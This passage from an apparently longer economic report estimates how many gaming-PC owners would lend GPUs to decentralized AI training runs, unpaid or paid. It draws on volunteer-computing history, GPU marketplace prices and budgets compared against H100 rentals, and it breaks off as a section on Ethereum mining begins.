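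Consilience came from Nous Research, which runs a training network called Psyche. According to an undated post on Nous Research's forum, the organizers of a run on Psyche's test network were accepting groups with 64 H100s, arranged in servers of eight, and planned to accommodate smaller contributors later. Each H100 is rated at about 990 TFLOP/s, so one such group has 1.6 times the rated computing power of the entire Pluralis-8B pool.

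Covenant-72B ran on Templar, which Epoch AI identified in December 2025 as the largest active network it could find. Templar's effective rate was 9 × 10^17 operations a second, about 100 times the average of about 9 × 10^15 for Pluralis-8B over its 40 days. Templar's higher rate is weak evidence of how many people would share a gaming PC, because it could come from a modest number of owners with many data-centre GPUs each.

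The July 2026 reinforcement-learning run on 14 Macs is a clearer example of pooling personal computers, though it still did its training on a data-centre GPU. If the estimate for Pluralis-8B is right, each run had only about a dozen personal computers working at once. Open runs have therefore tested the software for pooling home computers much more thoroughly than the supply of those computers.

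## How many owners join without pay

Volunteer computing has a much longer record than open AI training runs, and millions of people have given computing time to strangers for nothing.

In an unpaid pool, the joining rate, j, depends on rewards such as satisfaction, credit points or a place on a leaderboard. Most projects count machines rather than owners, so most of the rates below are active machines divided by machines in use. Machines that their owners have withdrawn are not counted.

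### Participation since 2000

Folding@home opened in October 2000. According to *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009), more than 40,000 people took part in roughly the first 12 months. They supplied 10,000 CPU-years, equivalent to 10,000 processors running nonstop for a year.

Anderson and Fedak estimated that volunteer projects had about 1 million hosts in total by early 2006, or 0.1% of the roughly 1 billion PCs in operation. They thought this share could rise ten- or a hundredfold as projects covered more subjects and publicised themselves better.

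The share of consumer PCs that join, j, has fallen since 2006. *Personal Volunteer Computing* (Lavoie and Hendren, 2018) reported 858,000 active computers on BOINC, the platform that most projects use. There were more than 2 billion consumer PCs by then, so j was about 0.04%. If j had risen tenfold since 2006, 20 million computers would have been active.

The number of volunteers fell faster than the number of machines. BOINC's 858,000 computers belonged to 175,000 people, or 4.9 per person, compared with 1.8 per person for SETI@home in 2006. Anderson writes that the early projects attracted about a million volunteers between 1999 and 2001, when the mass media covered them, and that about 200,000 were left by 2018. The people who stayed were the ones with many computers. A training run that allows two nodes per account, as Pluralis-8B did, would exclude many of their computers.

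Anderson blames the way BOINC works for part of the decline. Each project has to advertise under its own name, which confuses the public, and volunteers tend to stay with the projects they know. Starting a new project is therefore risky, and few institutions have tried.

BOINC's 560,000 GPUs in 2018 seem to include the weak graphics chips built into ordinary processors, so the count is not good evidence that GPU owners were much keener to join than PC owners in general. The whole network averaged 93 petaFLOPS (thousand trillion operations a second), which is at most 0.17 teraFLOPS per GPU, while a good gaming card from 2014 could manage about 5. Most of those GPUs must have been slow or rarely running BOINC tasks.

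Recent counts are even lower. GPUGRID listed 1,754 active computers in 2026. MilkyWay@home, an astronomy project, lists 11,618 that run Windows. Rosetta@home, which predicts protein structures, had about 55,000 active computers in September 2020 and about 23,000 at a later count.

### The Folding@home surge of 2020

At the start of 2020, about 30,000 devices were running Folding@home. In late February the project announced that it would simulate the proteins of the new coronavirus and asked for volunteers. Folding@home's *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!* reports that more than 400,000 new devices joined within two weeks. The total passed a million in under three months (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021, *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*).

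Zimmerman and colleagues, who include the project's leaders, think that people who felt helpless were glad to have something to do. SETI@home's announcement that it would stop on 31 March also helped, because it left tens of thousands of volunteers looking for a new project, according to Blockcast. So did Nvidia's appeal to gamers to donate GPU time. Some of those who joined were former Folding@home volunteers, so the surge partly drew on people whom the project had recruited over the previous 20 years.

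Tom's Hardware's *Folding@Home Network Breaks the ExaFLOP Barrier In Fight Against Coronavirus* reported 435,563 GPUs in late March, based on the project's statistics page. But according to Shilov (2020), in *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale*, that page counted every device that had returned work in the previous 50 days. A volunteer pointed out in a forum thread, *Statistics (not the usual...)*, that this would include machines that had dropped out, machines counted twice, and some very large but brief donations.

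Part of the apparent growth may also have come from a new way of counting. Another thread, *F@H OS Stats*, reports that on the night the page's format changed, the number of processor cores rose ninefold and the total computing power tenfold, from 47 to 474 petaFLOPS. New volunteers are very unlikely to account for such a large overnight increase.

Zimmerman and colleagues used a stricter method, counting only the devices that took part within a three-day window. They used a window because a volunteer's machine contacts the server only when it starts and finishes a task, which can take from tens of minutes to a few days. The count peaked at about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores. This is still higher than the number working at any one moment, because a gaming PC that ran on only one of the three evenings was counted.

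Zimmerman and colleagues estimated the peak throughput at 1.01 exaFLOPS (a billion billion operations a second), five times that of the fastest supercomputer of the time. GPUs supplied about 94% of it. However, the estimate counts the operations an ordinary processor would need to do each GPU's work, about 2.1 times as many as the GPU performs. The total is about 0.5 exaFLOPS if the GPUs' own operations are counted instead. The researchers also assumed that every GPU was slower than a good card from 2014, so the true figure could be higher.

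The project also had more volunteers than it could use. Its statistics page showed 2.4 exaFLOPS in April, but Tom's Hardware's *Folding@Home Now More Powerful Than Top 500 Supercomputers Combined* notes that the organizers couldn't supply every computer with work. Incoming results also overloaded the servers, according to IPS News. Some people presumably quit when their machines had no work, so better preparation might have produced a higher peak.

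The joining rate at the peak depends on how many GPUs were in use in 2020. Nvidia cited about 200 million GeForce gamers in those years. With that number as the base, the peak of 280,000 GPUs gives a joining rate of 0.14%, and bases from 100 to 300 million give rates from 0.28% down to 0.09%. The million devices were only about 0.05% of all consumer PCs, so owners of a separate graphics card seem to have been about three times as likely to join as PC owners in general.

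The share of privately owned gaming PCs that joined was below 0.14%, because companies and institutions also contributed. Strait (2020), in *Folding@home's fight against COVID-19 enlists big tech, gamers, pro soccer*, lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and CERN among the project's supporters. Spain's football league lent a supercomputer it normally uses to find illegal broadcasts of its matches, and Washington University installed the software on desktops its staff had left on campus. Strait also gives a total of over 4 million devices by June 2020, which counts every device that had joined by then.

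Most of the newcomers have since left. On 31 October 2025, Folding@home's computing power was 24.8 petaFLOPS, 2.5% of the 2020 peak on the same scale. HotHardware's *Folding@home Flexes 470 PetaFLOPS Compute, Surpassing Top Supercomputers In COVID-19 Research Push* gives 98.7 petaFLOPS for the beginning of March 2020, so the project is now about a quarter of its size before the pandemic. If each GPU still provides as much computing power as in the 2020 estimate, about 7,000 are left, or 0.004% of 200 million. The true number may be lower because cards have become faster.

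The speed of the decline is harder to establish. If the newcomers left at the same rate as SETI@home's volunteers, fewer than 1% remained after five and a half years. That fits the present level reasonably well, given that some of today's volunteers joined at other times.

Small teams can rank very high on Folding@home, as they can on GPUGRID. In January 2026, a team with about 40 active members ranked around seventh in the world for daily output, according to *Folding@Home January TeAm record run 2026* (2026).

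### Why people join and why they stop

Volunteers mostly give altruistic reasons for joining. In research on more than 400 active Folding@home participants, people said they wanted to contribute to science, and many had friends or relatives with the diseases the project studies. Surveys that Anderson cites found that most volunteers were middle-aged men who worked in IT.

These answers come from people who joined and stayed, so they don't show what would persuade anyone else. People may also prefer to say that they care about medical research than that they enjoy beating another team. Their behaviour suggests that competition matters a lot. In BOINC's early days, Anderson found that volunteers with credit on one project were reluctant to add another, where they would start from zero. BOINC then began to add up each volunteer's credit across projects. Even so, only 16.8% of SETI@home's users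 in 2006 took part in any other BOINC project.

There is less evidence on why people stop. Anderson mentions fans that speed up and disturb the owner, and films that stutter because BOINC has wrongly classed the computer as idle and started a GPU task. Volunteers also pay for the electricity. Rule changes can drive away the volunteers with the best hardware. Folding@home once offered bonus points for very large tasks that needed at least eight processor cores, then raised the minimum to 16. Hardware that people had bought for these tasks no longer qualified, and after many complaints the project ended the scheme in January 2015. An AI run that raises its memory requirement with each new model would risk the same reaction.

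Gamers may leave sooner than other volunteers. In *FAH hardware usage statistics?* (2015), a Folding@home volunteer compared the project's statistics for April 2014 and October 2015. The number of Windows machines fell by 75% and the number of Linux machines tripled, so he concluded that gamers had left and servers had arrived. But he also found that the number of current graphics cards had hardly changed, which means that many of the machines that left were probably old.

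### Willingness and behaviour

Anderson writes that, according to earlier studies, between 5% and 10% of people who learn about volunteer computing take part. He doesn't say whether the studies counted people who installed the software or only people who said they would. If the figure held for the general public, a million early volunteers would mean that only 10 to 20 million people had heard of SETI@home or its rivals after more than two years of mass media coverage. The 200,000 volunteers of 2018 would mean that only 2 to 4 million people knew about volunteer computing.

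Both numbers look far too low. The 5–10% more likely applies to people who hear a proper explanation from somebody they trust, or who say yes to a researcher but never install anything. A news story is a much weaker prompt. An organizer can't get 5% by advertising to gamers, but might within a small community of enthusiasts.

Intel, HTC and Samsung each released and promoted their own version of the BOINC software, but Anderson reports that none of them brought a significant long-term increase in volunteers. Lavoie and Hendren think complicated software is one of the remaining barriers. That may be true of BOINC, but the companies aimed their versions at ordinary customers, who still had to decide to install them.

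### Enrolment by default

If owners rarely bother to install software, a company could preinstall it. The largest trial of this kind was on the PlayStation 3. Sony released a Folding@home program for the console in March 2007, and from September 2008 included it in Life with PlayStation, a free service with other channels. Owners still had to start the program and couldn't use the console for anything else while it ran, so this wasn't strictly enrolment by default. But running the program took no technical knowledge, and every console had the same hardware.

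More than 15 million users took part before Sony closed the service in November 2012. Sony had sold about 70 million consoles by then, so around 21% of owners may have tried it. That would be roughly 200 times the joining rate for PCs in 2006.

However, those users gave only a little over 100 million hours in total, or less than seven hours each in more than five and a half years. That is an average of about 2,000 consoles running at any moment, or 0.003% of those sold. The true average may have been higher, because Folding@home passed one petaFLOPS in September 2007, largely thanks to the PlayStation, and 2,000 consoles could not have supplied even half of that without exceeding their processors' theoretical maximum speed. But even 20,000 consoles would be only 0.03% of those sold. Making it easy to join brought in millions of people who tried the program once or twice, but very few who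 kept it running.

Sony also ended the pool on its own, as any manufacturer that creates such a pool could.

PC software has occasionally included a similar function. From 2021, the security package Norton 360 included a program that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum on the customer's graphics card, and Norton kept 15% of the proceeds. The program ran only if the customer switched it on, but many customers still objected when they found it on their computers.

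None of these cases involved a program that shares the GPU unless the owner refuses. Such a program could enrol far more machines, since people seldom change settings. Even among SETI@home's volunteers, who cared enough to install the software, only 3.3% ever set the hours during which it could run. If a company with software on 100 million gaming PCs turned sharing on by default and half the owners left it on, the pool would have about 180 times as many GPUs as Folding@home had at its peak.

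Enrolling computers without their owners' consent faces legal and commercial obstacles. Owners would pay for the electricity and hear the fans. Regulators in many countries would probably treat it as a breach of consumer law. Microsoft's patent filing describes rewarding owners, which suggests that even a company with its reach expects to need to offer rewards.

No one has built a lasting pool of gaming GPUs on a comparable scale by enrolling machines without their owners' knowledge. In 2013, a competitive gaming league's software mined bitcoin on about 14,000 customers' PCs without their consent, and customers noticed after about two weeks. Criminal networks have enrolled more machines, but they shrink once security companies or the police identify them. A training run would be unusually hard to hide because it keeps the GPU busy and the internet connection full for hours at a time. An organizer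 that wants to publish or sell its model could not rely on machines enrolled this way.

### Would people donate to an AI model?

Medical research isn't the only cause that attracts volunteers. SETI@home drew them with the search for extraterrestrial life, which Lavoie and Hendren say captured the public's imagination. Training an AI model might similarly attract people who want powerful models to be open to everyone instead of belonging to a few companies. Unlike SETI@home volunteers, contributors could also use what the project produced. Teams and leaderboards would suit a training run as well as they suit protein folding.

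Folding@home lost most of its new volunteers in the following years, but a training run may need volunteers for only a month or two. An organizer that could attract many people within two weeks, and had the servers to admit them, wouldn't have to keep them for long.

The main difficulty is that people can use an open model for free without contributing to it. An owner whose GPU would supply one ten-thousandth of the computation gets the same model without joining, at worst a little later. People who contribute nothing also benefit from a cure for a disease, but medical volunteers are giving to patients, and fewer people are likely to see training a language model as a way to help others. Companies already give away the weights of strong models, so a volunteer-trained model would also have to offer something those models lack.

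Donors are even harder to recruit for a private model, where the organizer keeps the weights and sells access, because they would be working for a company for free. Giving them a share of the model would answer that objection and might attract people who would never donate. But a share of future revenue is a form of payment, and owners will compare its likely value with their electricity bill.

Folding@home's *Happy 2026! (belated)* (2026) reports that a team at Microsoft used simulation data produced on volunteers' computers to train an AI model that imitates such simulations with a fraction of the computation. This is weak evidence that volunteers would support AI training directly, because they donated computing time for medical research, and the post presents the model as a help to that research.

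The Pluralis runs provide the only direct evidence on AI training with small machines, and that evidence is rough. The table shows their joining rates alongside those of volunteer computing.

| Unpaid pool | Active machines or GPUs | Base | Joining rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All volunteer projects, 2006 | 1 million PCs | 1 billion PCs | 0.1% |
| BOINC, 2018 | 858,000 PCs | 2 billion PCs | 0.04% |
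| Folding@home, peak in 2020 | 280,000 GPUs | 200 million GPUs | 0.14% |
| Folding@home, 2025 | about 7,000 GPUs | 200 million GPUs | 0.004% |
| Node0, 2025 | 303 to 1,700 | 4 million qualifying PCs | 0.01–0.04% |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | at most 90 | 20,000–36,000 qualifying PCs | at most 0.25–0.45% |

The last row is the least certain, because the number of eligible machines could be several times higher or lower and Pluralis turned many applicants away. Still, j is plausibly higher among owners of 24 GB cards, who have spent a lot on their hardware and are often interested in AI.

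For an AI run that pays nothing, a reasonable range for j is 0.01% to 0.3%, with a central value of 0.05%. The low end applies if the run appeals to few people beyond those who already follow AI training projects. The high end is about twice the rate that Folding@home reached during a pandemic with help from companies. Reaching it would take a small, keen group of owners or a cause that most AI developers don't have. With entry rules like Node0's, the central value gives about 2,000 enrolled machines.

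## What owners must be paid

Payment could attract many owners who would never donate computing time. An owner's reservation price is the least they will accept per hour, and the joining rate at a given payment is the share of owners whose reservation price is no higher than that payment. If 2% of owners would join for 20 cents an hour and another 3% would join for 40 cents but no less, offering 40 cents gives a joining rate of 5%.

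Nobody seems to have surveyed gaming-PC owners about their reservation prices, so an estimate has to start from their costs. For an owner who only wants to be no worse off, the reservation price is

r = cW + d + b + S / H

Here c is the price of electricity per kilowatt-hour and W is the extra power in kilowatts. Wear on the hardware costs d per hour, and b is the hourly payment the owner wants for heat, noise, lost gaming time and risk. S is the one-off cost of joining, spread over the H hours the machine is connected.

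### The electricity floor

An RTX 4090 running at its full 450 W uses 0.45 kWh an hour. At $0.15 per kWh, that electricity costs about 7 cents an hour, so an owner paid less than that loses money.

Power draw depends on the card's settings, and MinerCompare's *GeForce RTX 4090* gives a range from about 200 W at reduced voltage to 450 W. The rest of the computer also uses electricity, which adds to the owner's cost if the computer would otherwise be off. The table assumes 600 W for a whole PC. Its highest electricity price is close to what German households pay.

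| Electricity price per kWh | Card limited to 250 W | Card at 450 W | Whole PC at 600 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.08 | 2.0 cents/hour | 3.6 cents/hour | 4.8 cents/hour |
| $0.15 | 3.8 cents/hour | 6.8 cents/hour | 9.0 cents/hour |
| $0.40 | 10.0 cents/hour | 18.0 cents/hour | 24.0 cents/hour |

A training node might use less than this on average, since the middle-stage GPUs in the Pluralis run were busy at most half the time. Some owners also have a lower floor, or none, because they have solar panels or their rent includes electricity. *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, from the price tracker GPUTable, showed an RTX 4090 for 6 cents an hour in September 2026. The host may have cheap power, but the listing could just as easily be a mistake.

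### Costs beyond electricity

In Agora's documentation, Avraham and colleagues write that an idle RTX 4090 in a consumer's computer has "zero marginal cost beyond electricity". They reason that the owner has no hardware to pay off, no data-centre cooling bill and no engineer on call. They are right about the purchase price, because the owner has already bought the card for games, but the other costs are harder to dismiss.

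Heavy use wears out a graphics card's fans and may lower its resale value. Payment needs to cover only the wear from the extra use, because cards lose value with age anyway. If 10,000 hours of training took $300 off the resale price, wear would cost the owner 3 cents an hour, but the $300 is a guess.

A 600 W computer also heats a room about as much as a small electric heater. The heat is welcome in winter, when an owner with electric radiators would recover most of the electricity cost through lower heating bills. In summer, an air conditioner that removes three units of heat per unit of electricity would add a third to the computer's electricity cost, or 3 cents an hour at $0.15 per kWh. Noise is harder to price, but someone who wants $2 a night to sleep next to a running PC for eight hours is asking for 25 cents an hour.

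The owner loses no gaming time if the software pauses for games, although the training run then loses a node. If the contract forbids gaming, an owner who would have played for two hours a day and values each hour at $1 loses $2 a day, or about 8 cents for each of the day's 24 hours. The owner could also use the card to mine cryptocurrency, but that earned only about 29 cents a day after electricity in May 2026, according to MinerCompare.

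The setup cost per connected hour depends on how long the run lasts. Suppose setup takes three hours and the owner values that time at $30 an hour. Over 100 days at the central availability of 0.4, the machine is connected for 960 hours, so setup costs about 9 cents per connected hour. Over a 40-day run like Pluralis-8B, it costs 23 cents. An installer that takes ten minutes would reduce either figure to about a cent or less.

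Internet use could also be expensive. A middle-stage node in Agora can exchange up to about 40 megabits per second between averaging rounds, which is 18 gigabytes an hour. At that rate, an owner with a one-terabyte monthly limit would reach it in less than three days.

Security worries may matter most, and they are hard to express as an hourly payment. The owner lets a stranger's software run continuously on a machine that may hold passwords and family photos, and may also have to open the home router to outside connections. Some owners would refuse at any realistic price.

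Excluding compensation for noise and risk, an owner in a country with average electricity prices might accept 12 or 13 cents an hour to run simple software that pauses during games. An owner who had to set up a server and give up gaming would need about 29 cents an hour. Agora's documentation is therefore nearly accurate for the first arrangement but far off for the second.

There is also indirect evidence against the claim. If 0.3–1% of Nvidia's 100 million RTX PCs have an RTX 4090, owners have between 300,000 and 1 million of them. Yet in March 2026, the price tracker gpu-hunt found only 243 offers of that card across six services, at an average of $0.60 an hour. The count excludes cards that were already rented. But if electricity were the only cost, far more owners should have offered their cards for a profit of 50 cents an hour, and competition would have pushed the price down towards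 7 cents. Either most owners have other costs, or the services make it hard for them to join.

### How a marketplace turns a price into supply

On vast.ai, the owner installs the hosting software and posts an offer with a price and an end date. *Rental types* describes three ways to rent. An on-demand renter pays the host's fixed price, and nobody can interrupt the job. A reserved renter pays in advance for a longer period and gets up to 50% off. Interruptible rental, which saves renters 50–80%, is an auction in which the highest bidder's job runs and the others wait.

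According to *How Much Money Can You Earn Renting Out Your GPU on Vast.ai?* (2026), each on-demand rental fixes the price and end date, and the host must keep the machine available until then. Withdrawing the offer stops new rentals but doesn't end existing ones, so an owner who takes the PC back during a rental for an evening of gaming breaks the contract.

Interruptible rental has a drawback even for a training run that can survive departures. Being outbid stops the job, so the node would have to warm up again when it returned.

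Owners receive only part of what renters pay. On vast.ai, renters typically pay about 25% more than owners earn, so owners get about 80% of the payment. Under its *Supplier Hosting Agreement* (2024), TensorDock takes 25% of the owner's earnings. If a renter pays 35 cents, the owner would get about 28 cents on vast.ai and 26 cents on TensorDock.

Hosts also earn nothing while they wait for a customer, because earnings build up by the second only while the GPU is rented (*GPU Hosting Earnings Calculator*). Suppose the host of an RTX 4090 earns 42 cents per rented hour, and the PC uses 600 W when busy and 100 W when idle. If the GPU is rented 57% of the time, as vast.ai's budget GPUs were before Pearl's miners arrived, the host makes about 18 cents per hour online after electricity. At 30%, that falls to 9 cents. MiningBoard advises hosts whose GPUs are rented less than 30% of the time to cut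 their on-demand price by 10% and their interruptible price by 15%.

An organizer with continuous work could pay owners a lower hourly rate than other renters do and still give them the same income, because their computers wouldn't sit idle. In this example, a guaranteed 27 cents an hour would be as good for the host as 42 cents an hour for 57% of the time.

### Rewards and penalties for uptime

Marketplaces favour machines that rarely go offline. Vast.ai uses automatic checks to decide which machines get a "verified" label, and *Understanding verification*, part of its documentation, says the company typically favours uptime of 99.99% or more, which allows 53 minutes offline per year. The documentation also ranks a machine with eight RTX 5090s far above one with a single card. Runpod, another rental company, removes machines from its pool if their reliability is below 98%, a threshold that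 allows about 14 hours offline per month.

TensorDock charges suppliers for downtime. A disconnection of between two minutes and an hour costs the supplier five hours' earnings, and a longer outage costs five times what the machine would have earned during it. If a renter wanted the machine around the clock and the owner took it back without notice for four hours every day, the penalties would cancel out the earnings from the other 20 hours. A supplier who wants to leave while customers are using the machine must also give a month's notice.

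Nobody seems to have measured whether such rules make owners stay longer. Even if machines on these services have long sessions, the rules may only have kept out owners whose sessions would have been shorter. Finding out would require offering a bonus to some randomly chosen owners and comparing the length of their sessions with that of the rest.

Longer sessions are worth more to an organizer. With Agora's warm-up of 6.9 hours and exponentially distributed session lengths, a node does useful work for 25% of its connected time if its sessions average five hours, and 71% if they average 20. At 35 cents per connected hour, a useful hour costs $1.40 from the first node and 49 cents from the second. The organizer could pay the second owner 99 cents per connected hour without paying more per useful hour than it pays the first.

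Paying only for useful hours would create the right incentive, but owners would bear the cost of warming up. A host with five-hour sessions would use four hours of electricity for each paid hour. At 9 cents an hour, the owner would need 36 cents per useful hour just to cover electricity.

### What renters pay and owners earn

The RTX 4090 rental prices below come from gpu-cost's *NVIDIA RTX 4090 rental price per hour* (June 2026), and those for the other cards come from overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* (14 November). The last column assumes that the host receives 80% of the rental price.

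| Card on vast.ai | Renter pays per hour | Host earns per rented hour |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, on demand | $0.52 | $0.42 |
| RTX 4090, interruptible | $0.18–0.25 | $0.14–0.20 |
| RTX 5090, typical offer | $0.67 | $0.54 |
| RTX 3090, typical offer | $0.20 | $0.16 |

The estimate for the RTX 5090 is within vast.ai's range of 30 to 60 cents an hour for hosts' earnings. The company calculates that a machine with four of these cards, rented 80% of the time, brings in $700–1,400 a month before electricity. If the machine uses 2.5 kilowatts when busy, the owner would pay about $220 a month for power at $0.15 per kWh and almost $600 at $0.40.

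Interruptible rental of one RTX 4090 pays much less. An owner whose PC is rented out for 12 hours every night makes about $20–40 a month after electricity at $0.15 per kWh, but would lose money at German electricity prices.

Other services also charged less than vast.ai's on-demand price. In April 2026, MiningBoard listed the RTX 4090 at 30 cents on io.net and 34 cents on Runpod. On 3 December, *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index* listed an RTX 3090 at 22 cents on Runpod's community tier, where outside hosts supply the machines. Runpod doesn't publish how often renters use these machines, so the hosts' average income is unknown.

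Salad is closer to a pool of consumer computers because its software runs on ordinary gaming PCs. In an undated announcement, Salad offered RTX 4090s from 18 cents an hour and RTX 3090s from 10 cents. These are also the prices renters pay, so owners must receive less. At 18 cents an hour, an RTX 4090 owner would keep at most 9 cents after paying 9 cents for electricity.

### How many of these machines are gaming PCs

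One reported total for vast.ai is 17,000 GPUs from 1,400 providers. The GPU count is plausible, since the company now advertises more than 20,000. The provider count is harder to confirm, but if the "hundreds of hosts" in *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue* are fewer than 1,000, those hosts average more than 20 GPUs each.

Vast.ai doesn't publish how many of its GPUs are consumer cards in homes, but its rules discourage owners from listing gaming PCs. According to *Verification stages*, a machine automatically fails verification if its owner uses it for gaming or as a desktop. To pass, it also needs a server edition of its operating system and a public internet address, which many home connections don't provide. Owners can list unverified machines, but verified ones rank higher in searches and attract more renters.

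Some hosts keep consumer cards at home in dedicated machines. Basu counted roughly 2,000 budget machines, which is a rough upper limit for this group, and some of those are certainly not in homes. Hosts probably offer almost no ordinary gaming PCs that they also play on.

Runpod used to accept individual hosts, but its *Community Cloud host program* is now closed to new ones. McKeag's *An update on the Community Cloud hosting application process* attributes the closure to the growth of Runpod's data-centre service, which offers the redundancy and uptime guarantees that business customers need. New partners for that service must supply at least 100 kilowatts of GPU servers, enough power for about 220 RTX 4090s at full load.

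Marketplace prices are therefore mostly what people charge for dedicated machines that stay on. Gaming-PC owners might accept less because they could still use their PCs in the evening, but those interruptions would also make the computing time they supply worth less.

### How supply responds to price

The most important number for a paid pool is the share of owners who would join at 20, 40 or 80 cents an hour, and nobody has measured it. Daily records of vast.ai's asking prices and GPU counts from October 2022 to November 2026 may allow a first estimate. *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations* (Wong, 2026) uses these records to study how missing data distort a price index, not how owners respond to prices. Estimating that response would be difficult because the records contain asking prices instead of completed sales, and because a busy period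 could raise prices and attract machines at the same time.

Pearl's launch gives a rough idea of how supply responds to price. The share of vast.ai's budget GPUs in use rose from 57% to 94% while their price rose by 38%. If the total stayed at about 2,000, the number rented rose by 65%. That implies an elasticity of about 1.6, meaning that a 1% higher price came with 1.6% more rented machines. But nearly all the increase could have come from machines that were already listed and idle, so it doesn't show that any new owners joined.

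The market for data-centre GPUs suggests that supply can respond very slowly to higher prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour. On-demand capacity still sold out, and customers who had it wouldn't give it up. With simple software and a trusted payer, the supply of home GPUs could respond faster, because gaming cards are already in people's homes, whereas data centres have to buy and install new chips.

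### A budget for 100,000 GPUs

An organizer who wants 100,000 RTX 4090s connected at every moment for 100 days needs 240 million GPU-hours, which would cost $84 million at 35 cents an hour. Availability doesn't change this total if the organizer pays only for connected hours, but it does change how many owners the organizer must recruit. With an availability of 0.4, that number is 250,000, because each owner is connected only 40% of the time on average.

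If the 35 cents go to the owners and a marketplace adds 25%, the bill rises to $105 million. If the organizer also pays for 18 gigabytes of traffic per GPU-hour at a hypothetical $2 per terabyte, that adds nearly $9 million. Keeping 10% more nodes as spares would add about $8 million more.

The alternative is to rent data-centre GPUs. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of actual H100 rentals at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, and a median advertised price of $3.53. An H100 is rated at about 990 TFLOP/s, six times the 165 TFLOP/s that gpu-hunt lists for an RTX 4090. Six RTX 4090s at 35 cents an hour each would cost $2.10 an hour, so they look cheaper than one H100.

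That advantage disappears when the cards are compared by useful output. The Pluralis run had a relative efficiency, e, of 0.63, and nodes also lose time warming up. The number of RTX 4090s that replace one H100 is 6 / (e × u), where u is the useful fraction. The table uses the earlier estimates of u for exponential session lengths. Its last column shows the highest price at which the RTX 4090s would cost no more than an H100 at $2.74.

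| Mean session | u | RTX 4090s per H100 | Hourly cost at $0.35 each | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.25 | 38 | $13.33 | $0.07 |
| 8 hours | 0.42 | 23 | $7.94 | $0.12 |
| 20 hours | 0.71 | 13 | $4.69 | $0.20 |
| 82 hours | 0.92 | 10 | $3.62 | $0.26 |
| 5 hours, with a 10-minute warm-up | 0.97 | 10 | $3.44 | $0.28 |

At 35 cents, the gaming cards are cheaper than H100s at $2.74 only if e × u is above 0.77. Eliminating warm-up wouldn't be enough, because e alone is below 0.77.

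With 20-hour sessions, the $84 million pool does as much useful work as about 7,500 H100s. Renting those for 100 days would cost $49 million at $2.74 an hour, or $63 million at the median advertised price. *How Much Does It Cost to Rent a GPU in the Cloud?* (2026) lists July prices for an H100 of $2.99 an hour at Runpod, $3.99 at Lambda and $6.16 at CoreWeave. At CoreWeave's published rate, the same capacity would cost $110 million, more than the home pool. Large customers usually negotiate discounts, but 7,500 H100s with fast connections between them might cost more than the index price.

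The break-even price leaves little room for agreement. With 20-hour sessions, the organizer shouldn't pay more than about 20 cents, and an owner who runs a whole PC on electricity at $0.15 per kWh needs at least 9 cents. At $0.40 per kWh, the electricity alone costs the owner 24 cents, so no price suits both sides. A paid pool would therefore attract mostly owners with cheap electricity, and so draw on fewer countries.

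Reinforcement learning could be a better use for paid home GPUs. The break-even price would be about 27 cents if the useful fraction were 0.94, as estimated earlier for the run on Macs, and e were again 0.63. Nobody has measured e for reinforcement learning on home GPUs.

### Why a larger pool costs more per machine

The 35-cent price comes from a market much smaller than the pool in the budget. Vast.ai has about a fifth as many GPUs of all kinds, and renters already use many of them. An organizer who wanted 100,000 would have to recruit new owners, first those who mind least and then those with expensive electricity or a PC in the bedroom. At an availability of 0.4, the organizer would need 250,000 RTX 4090s, which is at least a quarter of all of them if no more than a million exist.

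Raising the offer for new owners usually means raising it for existing ones, who would otherwise leave and rejoin at the new price. Suppose owners would supply 50,000 GPUs at 20 cents an hour and a total of 100,000 at 35 cents. The smaller pool costs $10,000 an hour and the larger one $35,000, so the additional 50,000 GPUs cost $25,000 an hour, or 50 cents each, although every owner is paid 35 cents.

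The rise in price depends on the elasticity of supply. This table shows a hypothetical case in which 20,000 GPUs are available at 35 cents and the organizer wants 100,000.

| Elasticity of supply | Price needed | Cost of 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.75 | $420 million |
| 2 | $0.78 | $188 million |
| 4 | $0.52 | $126 million |

The starting point is hypothetical, and a well-designed app could attract far more than 20,000 owners at that price. But even with an elasticity of 4, the bill is 50% higher than the original $84 million.

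The organizer could save money by paying owners different rates, for example based on local electricity prices. But owners compare earnings online, and those on lower rates would soon ask why. The organizer would also have to match competing offers, and Pearl's miners moved prices with less than 1% as many machines.

### Who would pay the premium

Some organizers can't rent data-centre GPUs at any price. SemiAnalysis reported that none were available to rent on demand in early 2026. Avraham and colleagues want training to continue, more slowly, if a government suddenly revokes cloud contracts. For a developer facing that risk, or one that a government has already cut off, a home GPU could still be worth renting at twice the price.

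This project would be hard to keep secret, because the organizer would have to advertise to hundreds of thousands of strangers and pay them regularly. A developer who wanted secrecy and had $84 million to spend might find it easier to hide a few small sites full of purchased chips.

A company that pays in something other than cash might not face a premium. Suppose a games store pays owners in store credit, which costs it 30 cents per dollar because games are cheap to supply. If owners value the credit like cash, $84 million of it would cost the store about $25 million, roughly half the price of the equivalent H100s. The saving would be smaller if owners spent the credit on games they would have bought anyway. Cryptocurrency networks can also pay with coins they create, as long as someone is willing to buy them.

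## What cryptocurrency mining shows about mass recruitment

Ethereum, the largest cryptocurrency after Bitcoin, paid GPU owners in newly created coins for mining from 2015 until 15 September 2022. No other scheme has paid for so many consumer-type graphics cards at once. Around 17 to 21 million were probably mining in the last weeks before payments ended, at least 60 times as many GPUs as Folding@home had at its peak. But most of them were in machines that people had built for mining, and only about half a million may have been in ordinary PCs with one card.

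### From hash rate to GPUs

A mining GPU guesses numbers and runs each one through a fixed calculation called a hash until a result falls below a target. The miner who finds such a number adds the next block of transactions to the network's records and collects a reward. Most miners joined pools, which combine their members' guesses and share the rewards.

The hash rate, H, is the number of guesses all miners make per second. Nobody can measure it directly, but Ethereum's software set a difficulty, which is the average number of guesses needed to find a block, and kept adjusting it so that blocks came about 13 seconds apart. The hash rate is therefore

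H = difficulty / average time between blocks

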